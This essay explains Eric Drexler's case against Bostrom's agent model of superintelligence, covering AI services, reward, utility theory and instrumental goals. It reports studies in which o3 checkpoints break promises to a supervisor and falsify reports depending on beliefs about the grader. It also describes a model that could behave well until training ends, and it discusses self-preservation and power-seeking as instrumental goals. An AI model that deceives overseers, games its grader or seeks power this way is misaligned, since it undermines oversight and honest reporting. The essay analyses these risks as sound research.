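# Eric Drexler's argument that intelligence does not require agency, and his case against Bostrom's model of superintelligence

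## What does Drexler dispute in Bostrom's picture of superintelligence?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical level of machine ability far above the best human performance in almost every intellectual field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the best-known account of what a machine with that ability might be like and why it might be dangerous. His account centres on an agent, a system that chooses actions to bring about the outcomes it aims for.

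Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, thanks K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early writing on nanotechnology, for advice on the book. Drexler later published a long dissent, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), through the same institute. He agrees that AI may come to outperform people at every kind of intellectual work, perhaps sooner than most expect, but denies that it must be an agent to do so.

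### Bostrom's agent

Bostrom defines superintelligence by competence: what counts is how well a system performs, whatever its construction. Drexler traces this kind of definition to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1966 imagined a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". (Drexler's complaint is that it runs together what a system can do and what it can learn to do.)

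Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. His machine therefore has a final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. Theorists often write such a goal as a utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number, higher for preferred outcomes. A utility maximiser is an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by how probable the action makes each outcome. Suppose utility is the number of paperclips that exist. One action yields ten paperclips for certain, and another gives an even chance of a thousand or none. The expected utilities are 10 and 500, so the maximiser picks the second action.

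Bostrom had already stated two theses about artificial agents in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and the book repeats them almost unchanged. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A machine could surpass every human scientist and still have computing more digits of pi as its only goal, and making it more intelligent would not necessarily change that goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with many different final goals would pursue the same means. The pi machine will compute more digits if it stays switched on, keeps its goal and has more computers, so it has reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. A machine that makes paperclips has the same reasons.

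Together the theses explain how an agent with a harmless-sounding goal could be catastrophic, since people use resources the agent could use and might interfere with its plans. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, not which are easy to build, and he allows that competition between similarly powerful agents could complicate the pursuit of resources.

Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph on which every point is a possible agent. The graph has room for any goal, however strange, but no obvious place for the kind of system Drexler has in mind, which performs brilliantly without aiming at any state of the world.

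### Bostrom on tools

Bostrom had considered something close to this. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in a 2012 essay that advanced AI could be a tool like Google Maps. *Superintelligence 16*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes the essay at length. Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can follow the route or ignore it, and the program has no reason to trick anybody. In Karnofsky's terms, a tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity and reports the answer, whereas an agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action.

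Bostrom replies that ordinary software is a poor model for safe superintelligence. It often fails to do what its programmers intended, and we survive the failures because the software is weak. He also thinks it "infeasible" to write special-purpose software for every task in a modern economy, and the tasks would change before anyone finished. Software that can learn new tasks by itself, and even discover tasks that need doing, would be more useful, and he regards this ability as general intelligence.

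Bostrom argues that a general intelligence built as a tool could still be dangerous. He imagines a programmer who supplies a formal test of success and leaves the machine to search for something that passes. The machine may find a solution that passes the test in a disastrous way, and the result would be much the same whether the machine or a trusting human carried it out. In a sophisticated search, the machine must also decide where to look and how to spend computing time. A good plan for the search might begin with seizing more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt. Since agent-like behaviour might arise this way without anybody intending it, Bostrom suggests that it may be better to build an agent on purpose, with its values kept separate from its beliefs so that engineers can inspect them. He leaves open which type of system would be safest.

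Bostrom's evidence comes from evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly vary and select designs. Researchers set one to produce an oscillator without a capacitor, a component that seemed indispensable. It turned the circuit board into a crude radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers and amplified them into the required oscillation. This is good evidence that a search can satisfy a test in ways nobody foresaw, with no agent involved, but much weaker evidence that a search will start acquiring resources for itself.

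*Superintelligence 16* also questions the model of a tool as a search for whatever passes a test. It points out that a very capable tool might instead, for example, describe the main consequences of a plan its user already has. Its designers would select its outputs for accuracy as descriptions, not for their effects on the world.

*Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, a philosophical paper, disputes the idea that agency could emerge from a narrow system by itself. It argues that an agent can form new beliefs by observing the world, but can derive new desires only from desires it already has, unless something outside it, such as a programmer, supplies them. The paper's example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, whose one desire concerns the arrangement of pieces on a digital board. On this account, getting better at chess will never give AlphaZero the broader desire to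 win matches, which would lead it to persuade people to play. The argument assumes that a system has the goal its programmer specifies, and whether training works that way is a large part of the dispute. It also does not rule out engineers giving a system a broad goal by mistake.

### Intelligence as a pool of services

Drexler wrote his report as a series of shared Google Docs between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. Its central model is Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), in which general intelligence is a growing pool of AI services, including services that develop new ones. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. The task typically has bounded results, resources and time.

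In Drexler's model, several services work together when someone wants a job done that no existing system can do. One interprets the request and asks for clarification, others propose designs, and others build and test a new system. Further services monitor the system in use and draw on feedback to produce the next version. The whole arrangement is general because it can keep extending itself to new tasks. No single system has to be able to do everything, and the system that performs the new job need not be able to build other systems.

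Drexler's running example is machine translation, a task that ends once the system has turned one text into another. Doing this superbly could require deep knowledge of psychology, history or chemistry, because texts cover such subjects. A system might have more knowledge of geophysics than any geophysicist and use it only to choose the right words in a translation. Drexler adds that if developers optimise the system for quality and efficiency, they push it to use its computation only for translating. Such a system has a vast model of the world but no goal of bringing about any particular state of it.

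### Three claims of different strength

Several claims travel together in the report, and they need different kinds of support.

Claim (a) is that intelligence does not entail agency. Drexler says that intelligent systems need not be utility-maximising agents, though such agents may be intelligent. The claim is about what is possible, so one clear example is enough, and the translator looks like one. Anyone who rejects the claim has to show that no system could translate at that level without acquiring aims in the world.

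Claim (b) is that services could do everything a general agent could. Drexler's test is whether a coordinated pool of systems could do theoretical physics and biomedical research, discuss and carry out designs for spacecraft, and automate the development of the next generation of AI. One good translator does not establish this claim, which requires that broad, messy jobs can be split among bounded services without losing much. Drexler supports that assumption mainly by analogy with software engineering, where large systems consist of smaller ones with defined functions.

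Drexler and Bostrom agree that something must be able to take on new tasks, but they disagree about where that ability lies. Bostrom says that nobody could write all the narrow programs in advance, and he puts the ability inside a single system that learns, reasons and plans. Drexler spreads it over a pool of many systems, which produces each program when a client needs it, so nobody has to write them all in advance. The two differ in a similar way over self-improvement. Bostrom fears that a machine able to develop software could rapidly improve itself. Drexler expects the same feedback, with AI speeding up AI research, but he expects it to come from a research process with many separate parts.

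Claim (c) is that there is little incentive to build general agents. Drexler reasons that if services already offer everything such an agent would, the incentive to build a risky, self-modifying one is "remarkably small". This is a forecast about people and companies, and the most vulnerable of the claims. It depends on (b) and on services being about as cheap and convenient as an agent that does the whole job. If companies build general agents anyway, (c) is wrong, but that doesn't affect (a).

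### The charge of anthropomorphism

Drexler thinks intelligence has seemed inseparable from agency because we have used people as our model of it. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a guide to his writing by a long-time reader, treats "a deep rejection of anthropomorphism" as a cornerstone of his view.

Bostrom himself warns against anthropomorphism at the start of his 2012 paper. He writes that human minds form a small cluster in the space of possible minds, and that an AI's motives could be far less like ours than those of a creature from another planet. Drexler thinks the warning should go further, because minds of any kind are a small cluster in the wider space of possible intelligent systems.

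Rational-agent theory began as an idealised description of human decision-makers. Theorists removed the human content, such as particular values and cognitive limits, but kept the role that a mind plays in a person, that of a single thing that takes in the situation and decides what to do. Drexler calls this role a "mind-shaped slot". A paperclip maximiser can have completely alien goals and still fill the same slot that a human mind does. Drexler (2018) also gave a historical reason in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a London talk with the same title as the report. When people first discussed advanced AI, there was little real AI to look at, so they extrapolated from human thought.

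The report sets evolved intelligence beside the engineered kind, and these are some of the contrasts:

| Feature | Evolved intelligence | Engineered AI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new abilities | Gradual evolution | Research and development |
| Origin of each instance | Birth and growth | Downloading files |
| Basis for learning | Individual experience | Pooled training data |
| Measure of success | Reproduction | Fitness for a purpose |
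| Continuous existence | Necessary | Optional |
| Agency directed at the world | Necessary | Optional |

The last two rows matter most for the dispute. An animal that stopped existing between tasks, or had no aims in the world, would leave no descendants. A translation program can run for two seconds and stop, and its developers will still copy it if the translation was good. But if agency is optional, engineers can also choose to include it, so the contrast supports (a) but does little for (c).

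Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, develops the point by comparing what evolution and training select for. Every intelligence we have known came from biological evolution, which selects organisms for survival and reproduction, so we would expect hunger, fear and attachment to one's own life. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it performs better on a task. This does not automatically favour a model that tries to stay in existence. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, draws a similar contrast between the built-in drives of evolved creatures and the narrow, context-dependent targets of digital systems.

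This is a strong reply to someone who assumes that any intelligent machine must value its own survival as animals do, but Bostrom does not assume that. He says designers could make an agent that places no final value on its survival, and argues that it would often protect itself anyway, as a means to whatever goal it did have. To answer him, Drexler needs the further premise that selection for task performance does not produce systems with lasting goals in the world. The difference between evolution and training makes that premise more plausible but does not establish it.

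The same limit applies to the whole diagnosis. If people would picture advanced AI as a mind whether or not it was going to be one, then the ease with which they picture it is no evidence that they are right, though they could still be right. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), a sympathetic account of the report, shows how easy it is to go from treating an intuition as unreliable to treating it as false. The reviewer noted that Google Translate and AlphaGo were separate systems, saw no reason to write one AI that both translates and plays Go, and attributed the contrary expectation mostly to anthropomorphism. Developers went on to build single models that translate, write code and solve mathematical problems. Having many skills does not make a model an agent, so these models do not refute (a), but in this case the intuition was a better guide to what companies would build than the diagnosis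 was.

Drexler grants that others have argued persuasively that mind-like superintelligence is an "attractor", a form that AI development could fall into by design or by accident. But he questions how much of the range of capable systems would tend toward that form.

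## Does learning or optimisation give a system goals of its own?

Drexler argues that training a system to do a task well will not usually turn it into an agent. One reason he gives is that learning and acting are separate activities in AI, so the finished system need not pursue the reward used to train it. He also argues that optimising a system hard for one task removes whatever is unnecessary for that task.

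### Learning and competence

We call a child intelligent if she learns quickly, even if she can't do much yet, but we call a physicist intelligent because of what she can already do. Drexler argues in his Future of Humanity Institute report that the usual definitions of superintelligence describe the physicist's kind of intelligence and imply, without stating it, that the child's kind comes with it. We rarely notice the difference because the two are so intertwined in people.

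Drexler distinguishes intelligence from learning by imagining a brilliant scientist who can no longer form long-term memories because of a drug or a neurological defect. She could still solve hard problems, and we would still call her intelligent. AI developers routinely separate the two when they train a model, stop training it, and release it as fixed software, so the millionth user gets the same parameters as the first.

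Drexler also notes that AI systems can learn and perform separately, unlike people, who learn as they perform. A deployed model need not learn from experience, whereas people can't help doing so. For example, a fleet of self-driving cars can drive without learning, and the company can train a new version on their pooled records for every car to download.

The separation matters for safety because engineers can test a fixed system before release and know that users will get the same system. In his later *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, Drexler complains that a vast safety literature assumes instead that advanced AI will modify itself in use.

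None of this shows that a fixed system has no goals. The expert with amnesia still wants to eat, and presumably wants to solve the problem in front of her. The software in a homing missile doesn't learn in flight, but it still steers toward a target. Drexler's distinction addresses the worry that a system will change after engineers have checked it, but whether it already had goals by then depends on its training.

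### What reward does

In reinforcement learning, a model tries things, a grader gives the results a score, called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This does not imply that the model wants reward or that reward is its utility function.

Drexler objects that this confuses three levels. Developers choose between training methods and keep the ones they approve of. The training system runs copies of the model, records what happens and updates the parameters. It gives out rewards but receives none, and running the copies only uses up resources. The trained model performs tasks, and can do so without receiving any reward. It does not have to be an agent, since researchers have used reinforcement learning to design image-recognition networks.

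A small model shows how reward can shape behaviour and then disappear. The model chooses between A and B and has a score for each, starting at 0. It turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Equal scores give each option a probability of 0.5.

Suppose the model picks A and earns a reward of 1. A standard policy-gradient rule raises the score of the chosen option by the reward times one minus its probability, and lowers the score of the other by the reward times that option's probability. With a step size of 1:

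- New score for A: 0 + 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5
- New score for B: 0 − 1 × 0.5 = −0.5
- New probability of A: e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5) ≈ 1.65 / (1.65 + 0.61) ≈ 0.73

If the developer stops training here, the released model consists of the scores 0.5 and −0.5 and the softmax rule. It has no reward term, and it will keep choosing A about 73% of the time even if nobody rewards it again.

The example also shows why reward is not utility. If the reward had been 2, the same step would have moved the scores to 1 and −1, and the probability of A to 0.88. But doubling every number in a utility function would not change any choice a utility maximiser makes. Drexler's own example is DeepMind's work on agents that learn several Atari games. The games are scored on unrelated scales, so the researchers could not add up the points as if they measured one kind of value. They had to keep adjusting the rewards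 to give useful learning signals across games and stages of training.

Drexler accepts that reinforcement learning can still be dangerous. He imagines a system with internet access whose objective is to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet on a fall in the markets and then crash a power grid. He says that keeping the three levels separate gives people opportunities to intervene, but they may not use those opportunities or may merge the levels.

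### What a trained model may have learned

A trained model could pursue reward even without a reward term. The two-score model is too simple to pursue anything, but a large language model can represent a grader, predict what the grader will approve of and choose accordingly. If choosing that way scores well, training will strengthen the tendency, which will remain in the parameters when the developer switches the grader off.

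Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave the general form of this objection in 2019, under the name "learned optimisation". A learning algorithm searches for a model that scores well. The model it finds may itself be an optimiser, which searches for actions that do well by an objective of its own. That objective can differ from the training score, as long as it led to good scores during training. They compare this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for reproduction but produced people who want many other things and use contraception.

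The objection starts from Drexler's own distinction between the training score and the trained model. Because the two are separate, knowing what the developer rewarded does not tell us what the model aims at, if anything. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. Both rules scored equally well as long as the coin lay at the right-hand end of the level. The case shows that training can teach the wrong rule, but not that the agent was searching for anything internally.

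Drexler's discussion of curiosity gives a partial answer. Researchers sometimes reward agents for exploring, because long sequences of actions are hard to learn from a single reward at the end. He argues that curiosity and imitation, even over an unlimited range of bounded tasks, do not directly produce a human structure of goals, such as ambitions for one's life. That seems right, but learned optimisation only requires a goal that scores well, which could be quite unlike a human one.

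### Testing for reward-seeking

A model that does what its grader rewards and a model that does what its developers intend will behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believed about the grader. ("Believed" here means that the models had absorbed a claim well enough to act on it.)

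The researchers generated thousands of fictional documents, such as training manuals and news articles, and trained two copies of a model on opposite versions. In one version, the grader liked one coding style and users liked another. In the other, these preferences were reversed. A model that follows the grader will switch styles to match the grader's preference. The researchers made the preferences conflict because a model that acted only to please users might otherwise use the grader's preference as a guide to what users liked.

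They first tried the method on models they had trained to please one party, and it mostly identified the right party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four coding evaluations.

The main experiment used four checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, from a run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers made 36 altered copies of each checkpoint and ran them on 14 coding evaluations. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader. This increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and uncertain on the other two. Results changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership.

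Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and could then complete the task only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it did so:

| Checkpoint | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
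| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the large change was the fall to 9% when it learned that the grader favoured honesty, even though its developers supposedly wanted the task finished. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

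This is strong evidence against treating reward as a training signal that leaves no trace in what the model pursues. Even after the reward term has gone, a representation of the grader can remain in the model and guide its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally represents its grader, and that suppressing this representation changes the model's behaviour and lowers its training reward.

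The o3 results are weaker evidence for an agent of Bostrom's kind. The experiments measure sensitivity to a grader's preferences on particular tasks, mostly in coding. They do not show whether approval is the model's final goal or a means to another, or whether any goal lasts beyond the task. The effect also does not appear in every model trained with reinforcement learning. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and could not. o3 and Olmo 3 differ in too many ways to tell why the results differed.

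### How training spreads traits nobody rewarded

Training can make a trait more common without rewarding it. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and it flatters the user in 60% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, or 40% of answers overall. Training that rewards only correctness and raises the share of correct answers to 90% would also raise the share of flattering answers to 56%, if the 60% and 20% rates stay the same.

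*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this process with the Price equation, which biologists use to relate the spread of a trait to its correlation with reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. The paper's simplest test uses a model with a finite set of actions and a trait that does not appear in the reward function. With the reward function held constant, the trait became more common when it correlated positively with the quality of an action and less common when it correlated negatively. The paper also tests the equation on small language models.

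Reward-seeking could spread particularly well because working out what the grader rewards may help on every task, while a trick for passing one kind of test earns reward only on that kind of test. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to show that reward-seeking can dominate after sufficiently varied training, even if it starts out very improbable. For real systems this is still a hypothesis, and researchers are only beginning to build the tools to test it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it on a range of models and training set-ups.

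These results complicate Drexler's comparison between evolution and training, because a trait can spread without anyone selecting for it. But if varied training is what favours reward-seeking, a system trained only to translate should be under less pressure to seek reward than one trained on a wide range of tasks. That would support the narrow services Drexler recommends.

### Models that keep memories

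The line between learning and performance has become less clear since 2019, because some AI systems now learn, in the everyday sense of the word, while they are in use. A language model with fixed parameters can pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. Many AI assistants and agents also save notes and read them in later sessions.

Drexler counts the ability to learn as one more capability, mentions research in which training produced new learning algorithms, and accepts that developers can combine learning and action in one system. The distinction between learning and acting still holds, but it is less reassuring. For example, an agent can write down an unfinished plan on Monday and resume it on Tuesday without any change to its parameters. Engineers who tested the model before release could not have tested how it behaves with those notes, because the notes did not exist yet.

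Developers can still control such a system in a way that nobody can control a person. Drexler points out that digital systems have physically distinct memory, so developers can cleanly separate performing a task from accumulating what was learned. A developer can read an agent's notes, delete them, or start the next task without them. This would be much harder if the model's parameters changed as it worked, because the new knowledge would be spread through millions of numbers.

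Learning also happens more slowly, from one release to the next, when developers train new models on records of what earlier ones did. In 2023 Drexler remarked that language models do not seek updates to their parameters. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes a model that at least takes such updates into account. In standard evaluations that never mentioned training, GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that its outputs might become training data, and that misbehaving now could make misbehaviour more likely later. In these examples it seemed to think it was protecting the goals its developers intended. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training was over.

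### Optimisation as a constraint

Drexler argues that for many tasks, greater optimisation power reduces danger, whereas many writers on AI risk think it increases danger. Engineers who optimise a vehicle for one purpose make it worse for others, so a race car can't carry a busload of passengers. In the same way, he says, an efficient translation system will never plan a route for a vehicle.

Suppose developers score a translator on the quality of its output, minus penalties for computation and unwanted side effects. With a quality of 90 and a computation penalty of 10, it scores 80. Adding a route planner leaves quality unchanged but raises the computation penalty to 15, so the score falls to 75. Commandeering a stranger's computer might raise quality to 95, but with the computation penalty still at 10 and a side-effect penalty of 20, the score would be only 65. The harder the developers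 optimise for this score, the more reliably they will eliminate both the planner and the theft.

Drexler states two conditions. The task must be bounded in space, time and scope, so that remote effects add nothing to the score. The objective must also penalise resource use and side effects that matter to people, so someone must detect and quantify those effects. Drexler suggests training models to predict what people would approve of. The argument also depends on developers being able to remove an off-task ability without damaging the abilities the task requires.

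Reward-seeking is a further difficulty because optimisation removes whatever does not sufficiently improve the score developers actually use, and that score may not match the task they had in mind. For someone who wants working code, a model's speculation about its grader wastes computation. But optimisation will keep the speculation if it raises the score enough to outweigh the computation it uses. Stronger optimisation then constrains the system to do what the grader scores highly, even where that differs from the intended task.

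### General models in narrow roles

In his January 2019 report, Drexler predicted that abilities far from a system's focus would be "reliably absent", such as theorem-proving in a vision system or vehicle guidance in a translation system. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2 a month later, and developers have since come to rely on foundation models, which they train on very broad data and then adapt to particular jobs. Drexler's forecast was wrong about leading AI systems, some of which can both translate and prove theorems.

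One reason a system may have abilities beyond its assigned task is that the same knowledge can be useful for several tasks. Drexler's superb translator, for example, has to know chemistry, which is useful for other things too. Another reason is cost. Suppose a company wants to automate ten tasks. Training a separate model from scratch for each would cost 100, or 1,000 in total. A general model that costs 300 to train and 5 to adapt to each task would cost 350 in total. Drexler expected pressure on costs to strip out off-task abilities, but here it favours the general model, because the company is minimising the total cost of all ten tasks.

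Drexler conceded much of this in 2023. He wrote that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but language models showed that a single general technology could provide many different ones. He accepted that this significantly weakened, but did not defeat, his argument that a general agent would be more complex to build than a set of services. He replied that developers can give a general model a focused role, such as translator or coding assistant, with further training or just with instructions, and that the specialised version performs better, costs less and behaves more reliably.

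The reply fairly describes how people use many of these models, but it loses part of the original safety argument. A bus stays out of races because it can't compete in them, whereas a foundation model used as a translator can still do other tasks. Its instructions, its trained dispositions and its operators' controls keep it to translating. This reliance on trained dispositions makes the o3 results troubling, since they suggest that a disposition such as honesty may depend on what the model predicts its grader will reward. Models adapted from the same foundation model may also share its faults.

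Optimising for a task still narrows a system's abilities to some extent when running costs matter more than training costs. A company that translates billions of sentences has good reason to compress a general model into a small translator, which is likely to lose many of the abilities that translation doesn't need. Drexler's race car analogy fits such cases, but it fits poorly for jobs such as managing a company or leading a research project, where almost any ability may be useful and optimisation has little to strip away.

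## Must a highly capable system maximise utility or seek power?

In his Future of Humanity Institute report, Drexler argues that a system that can do almost any job might not be a utility maximiser, and that a utility maximiser might have no reason to seek power. Philosophers have since examined the second point in more detail than he did.

### What the utility theorem requires

One reason to expect a rational system to maximise utility comes from a theorem of the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It applies to agents whose preferences meet four conditions:

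- The agent can compare any two gambles.
- Its preferences never run in a circle.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- If it prefers A to B, it still does so after someone mixes the same chance of a third outcome into both.

For any such agent, there is a way of assigning numbers to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number.

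It is tempting to conclude that a superintelligence, which presumably wouldn't have circular preferences, must resemble Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. Drexler replies that the conditions are trivially easy to meet. To violate them visibly, a system has to make choices that no utility function could produce, and many systems never will:

- A system that does nothing makes no inconsistent choices.
- A system that is indifferent to everything fits a utility function that gives every outcome the same number.
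- A system that acts only once can't contradict itself. Its choice fits a function that gives the result 1 and everything else 0.
- A translator that works as a fixed function, always returning the same output for a given input, fits a function that gives that output 1 and any other output 0.

The translator fits such a function however intelligent it is.

The case for consistency is stronger for an agent that acts many times. A bookmaker can offer an agent with incoherent probabilities a set of bets that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. But Bostrom himself doubts that this gives agents a strong general reason to remove every inconsistency, since an agent that never meets such a bookmaker, or refuses to bet, loses little. Even a fully consistent agent could have almost any utility function, so concluding that it would be a dangerous maximiser requires a further premise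 about its goals.

### Groups of rational agents

Drexler also rejects the idea that a group of rational agents must itself act as a single rational agent. In a standard counterexample from voting theory, three AI services, each with consistent preferences, vote on plans X, Y and Z. From best to worst, one ranks them X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. By two votes to one, the group prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. No utility function fits these choices, because it would have to give X a higher number than Y, Y a higher number than Z, and Z a higher number than X.

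Drexler adds that a client can consult one service and then ask its competitor to criticise the answer. Anyone who models the two services as a single agent assumes that the client cannot do this.

Some groups behave like a single maximiser. If the three services shared a ranking, their votes would match it. The departments of a company compete for money and staff, but a rival can often predict the company's actions by assuming that it seeks profit. Drexler accepts that people could assemble services into a single agent, and that agents might emerge unintentionally from a pool of services. His argument shows only that a pool of services need not be a maximiser. Whether a particular pool is one depends on how people connect its services.

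### Turning one thesis against the other

Drexler's main argument about power uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to limit the reach of instrumental convergence. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
2. So a superintelligent system could have a goal of limited scope and duration, such as translating one sentence.
3. Bostrom's instrumental goals help only agents whose final goals reach into the future.
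4. So a system can be superintelligent and have no reason to pursue them.

Bostrom lists five instrumental goals, and attaches exceptions to all of them:

| Instrumental goal | Why it usually helps | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | A copy could do the work instead |
| Goal-content integrity (keeping the same final goals) | An agent will serve its present goals later only if it still has them | Changing goals could win a partner's trust |
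| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | The agent has reliable expert advice |
| Technological perfection | Better tools get more from the same inputs | Development costs more than the tools would be worth |
| Resource acquisition | Matter and energy serve almost any project | Acquisition is expensive, or rivals already hold everything |

(His example of an animal with little use for intelligence is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good and digests part of its own brain.)

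To illustrate the third step of Drexler's argument, suppose a system does 100 translations an hour and could stop translating for one hour to double its speed.

| Length of task | Translations without upgrade | Translations with upgrade | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| 2 hours | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 1,000 hours | 100,000 | 199,800 | 99,800 |

For a task of T hours, the gain is 100T − 200, so the upgrade is worthwhile only if the task lasts more than two hours. The system is equally intelligent in every row, and whether it benefits from self-improvement depends only on the length of the task. Task length also affects whether survival is useful, since a system with a one-hour task gains nothing by ensuring that it will still be running tomorrow.

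A company with 1,000 hours of translation to do would want a faster system. In Drexler's model, the company orders the upgrade from a separate development service, whose task ends when the new version is ready, so the translation system doesn't need to have the upgrade as a goal.

A goal can be narrow without being bounded in this way. Drexler recalls that around 1990 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, remarked that a machine trying to play the best possible game of chess could have a reason to turn all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. The goal is narrow because it concerns only chess, but "the best possible game" sets no limit on time or resources.

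### What the argument leaves open

The orthogonality thesis is about agents, so Drexler can use it to argue that intelligent agents could have small goals, but not that intelligence can exist without goals. To argue that, he relies on a separate claim, that systems which prove theorems or translate books are not agents in any ordinary sense. The difference matters because an agent with the goal of getting a good translation may get one in a way nobody expected, whereas a program that computes a translation and then ends does not weigh other possible actions.

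Drexler's argument also doesn't show that a highly capable system would probably avoid seeking power, only that it could. Bostrom says that the instrumental goals he identifies serve a "wide range" of final goals, which leaves room for many exceptions. Drexler acknowledges this, and criticises the common assumption that the thesis covers all intelligent systems. To show that power-seeking would be rare, he also needs the claim that nearly all practical tasks are bounded or easy to bound. He examines the tasks involved in running a service, such as consulting users, choosing systems, supplying resources and monitoring quality, and finds that each has to be finished without undue cost or delay.

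That is plausible for those jobs but less so for keeping a computer network secure indefinitely. Developers could divide the work into weekly tasks. But if they score the system only on this week's break-ins, it has no reason to fix a weakness that attackers will exploit next month. If they also score the condition in which it leaves the network, they have put the future back into its goal. They can still restrict what the system may do, but then safety depends on the restrictions and no longer on the shortness of the task. (It is a separate question whether training a system on a bounded task gives it a bounded goal.)

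### Can a limited goal lead to unlimited activity?

Bostrom thinks even a limited goal could lead an agent to take over everything. Suppose an AI's goal is to make a million paperclips. Bostrom argues in his book that it would have no reason to stop when it reached the target, because it could never be completely certain that it had succeeded, so counting the paperclips again would always have a higher expected utility than doing nothing. In his 2012 paper, he makes the same point about an agent that wants only 32 paperclips and keeps acquiring resources to run more tests.

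Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 1 to success and 0 to failure, and is 99.9% sure it has succeeded. Recounting, and correcting any error, would raise this to 99.99%, adding 0.0009 to its expected utility. A second recount with better equipment would raise it to 99.999%, adding 0.00009. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, so an agent with no better way to raise its expected utility will keep recounting.

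If every recount carries a penalty of 0.0001, one recount is still worth making, but the penalty for the next would exceed its benefit, so the agent stops.

Bostrom allows for this. He says that the 32-paperclip agent could pursue unlimited resources if doing so had "no relevant cost", and in his book he exempts an AI whose goal penalises plans with excessively wide effects on the world. Drexler's bounded tasks include such penalties. The two therefore agree about what an agent would do if its goal sufficiently penalised resource use and wide effects. Bostrom treats these penalties as a special feature that designers would have to add, whereas Drexler thinks they come naturally with services, because clients care about cost and delay.

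A deadline alone doesn't rule out power-seeking. *Superintelligence 12*, another post for the online reading group on Bostrom's book, points out that building infrastructure is less worthwhile than pursuing the goal directly when the time horizon is short and the goal needs few resources. But an agent that must make a million paperclips by Friday could still take over other people's factories first if that improved its chances.

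Penalising the agent for its own effort isn't enough either. Bostrom observes that an agent with self-replicating space probes could gather the resources of distant star systems by launching one probe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use those resources to build more computers and stronger defences. The penalty would have to cover everything the plan consumed, including the resources used by the probes, and someone would have to measure that total.

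Another possible solution is to require only a high enough probability of success. *A Little Puzzle about Termination* objects that the agent could never be certain it had reached that probability, so the checking might start again. An agent that stopped at the first result that looked good enough would avoid this, but it would not be maximising expected utility. This supports Drexler's argument, because it suggests that the endless checking comes from maximising utility with no penalty for further checking, rather than from intelligence.

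### Tropisms

Drexler expects Bostrom's five instrumental goals to appear anyway, as features of an economy of AI services. He calls them tropisms, after the way a plant grows towards light without planning to. Software tends to survive if it does valuable work and doesn't disrupt its own operation. Security services protect other programs from tampering, but also allow those programs to be upgraded or replaced. Competition produces better technology through many separate research projects. Services acquire resources mostly by earning them, though Drexler also mentions theft and fraud.

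He compares this with a natural ecosystem or today's economy, neither of which has a will, although we can describe them as having one if we find that useful. He also rejects the idea that such a system would turn itself into an agent to pursue the five goals better, because it would already have to be an agent to act for that reason.

The lack of an overall plan is only partly reassuring, because an economy can clear a forest without anyone wanting the forest gone. But a government that tries to stop the clearing doesn't face a single opponent that anticipates each new law and plans around it, as it would with Bostrom's superintelligence.

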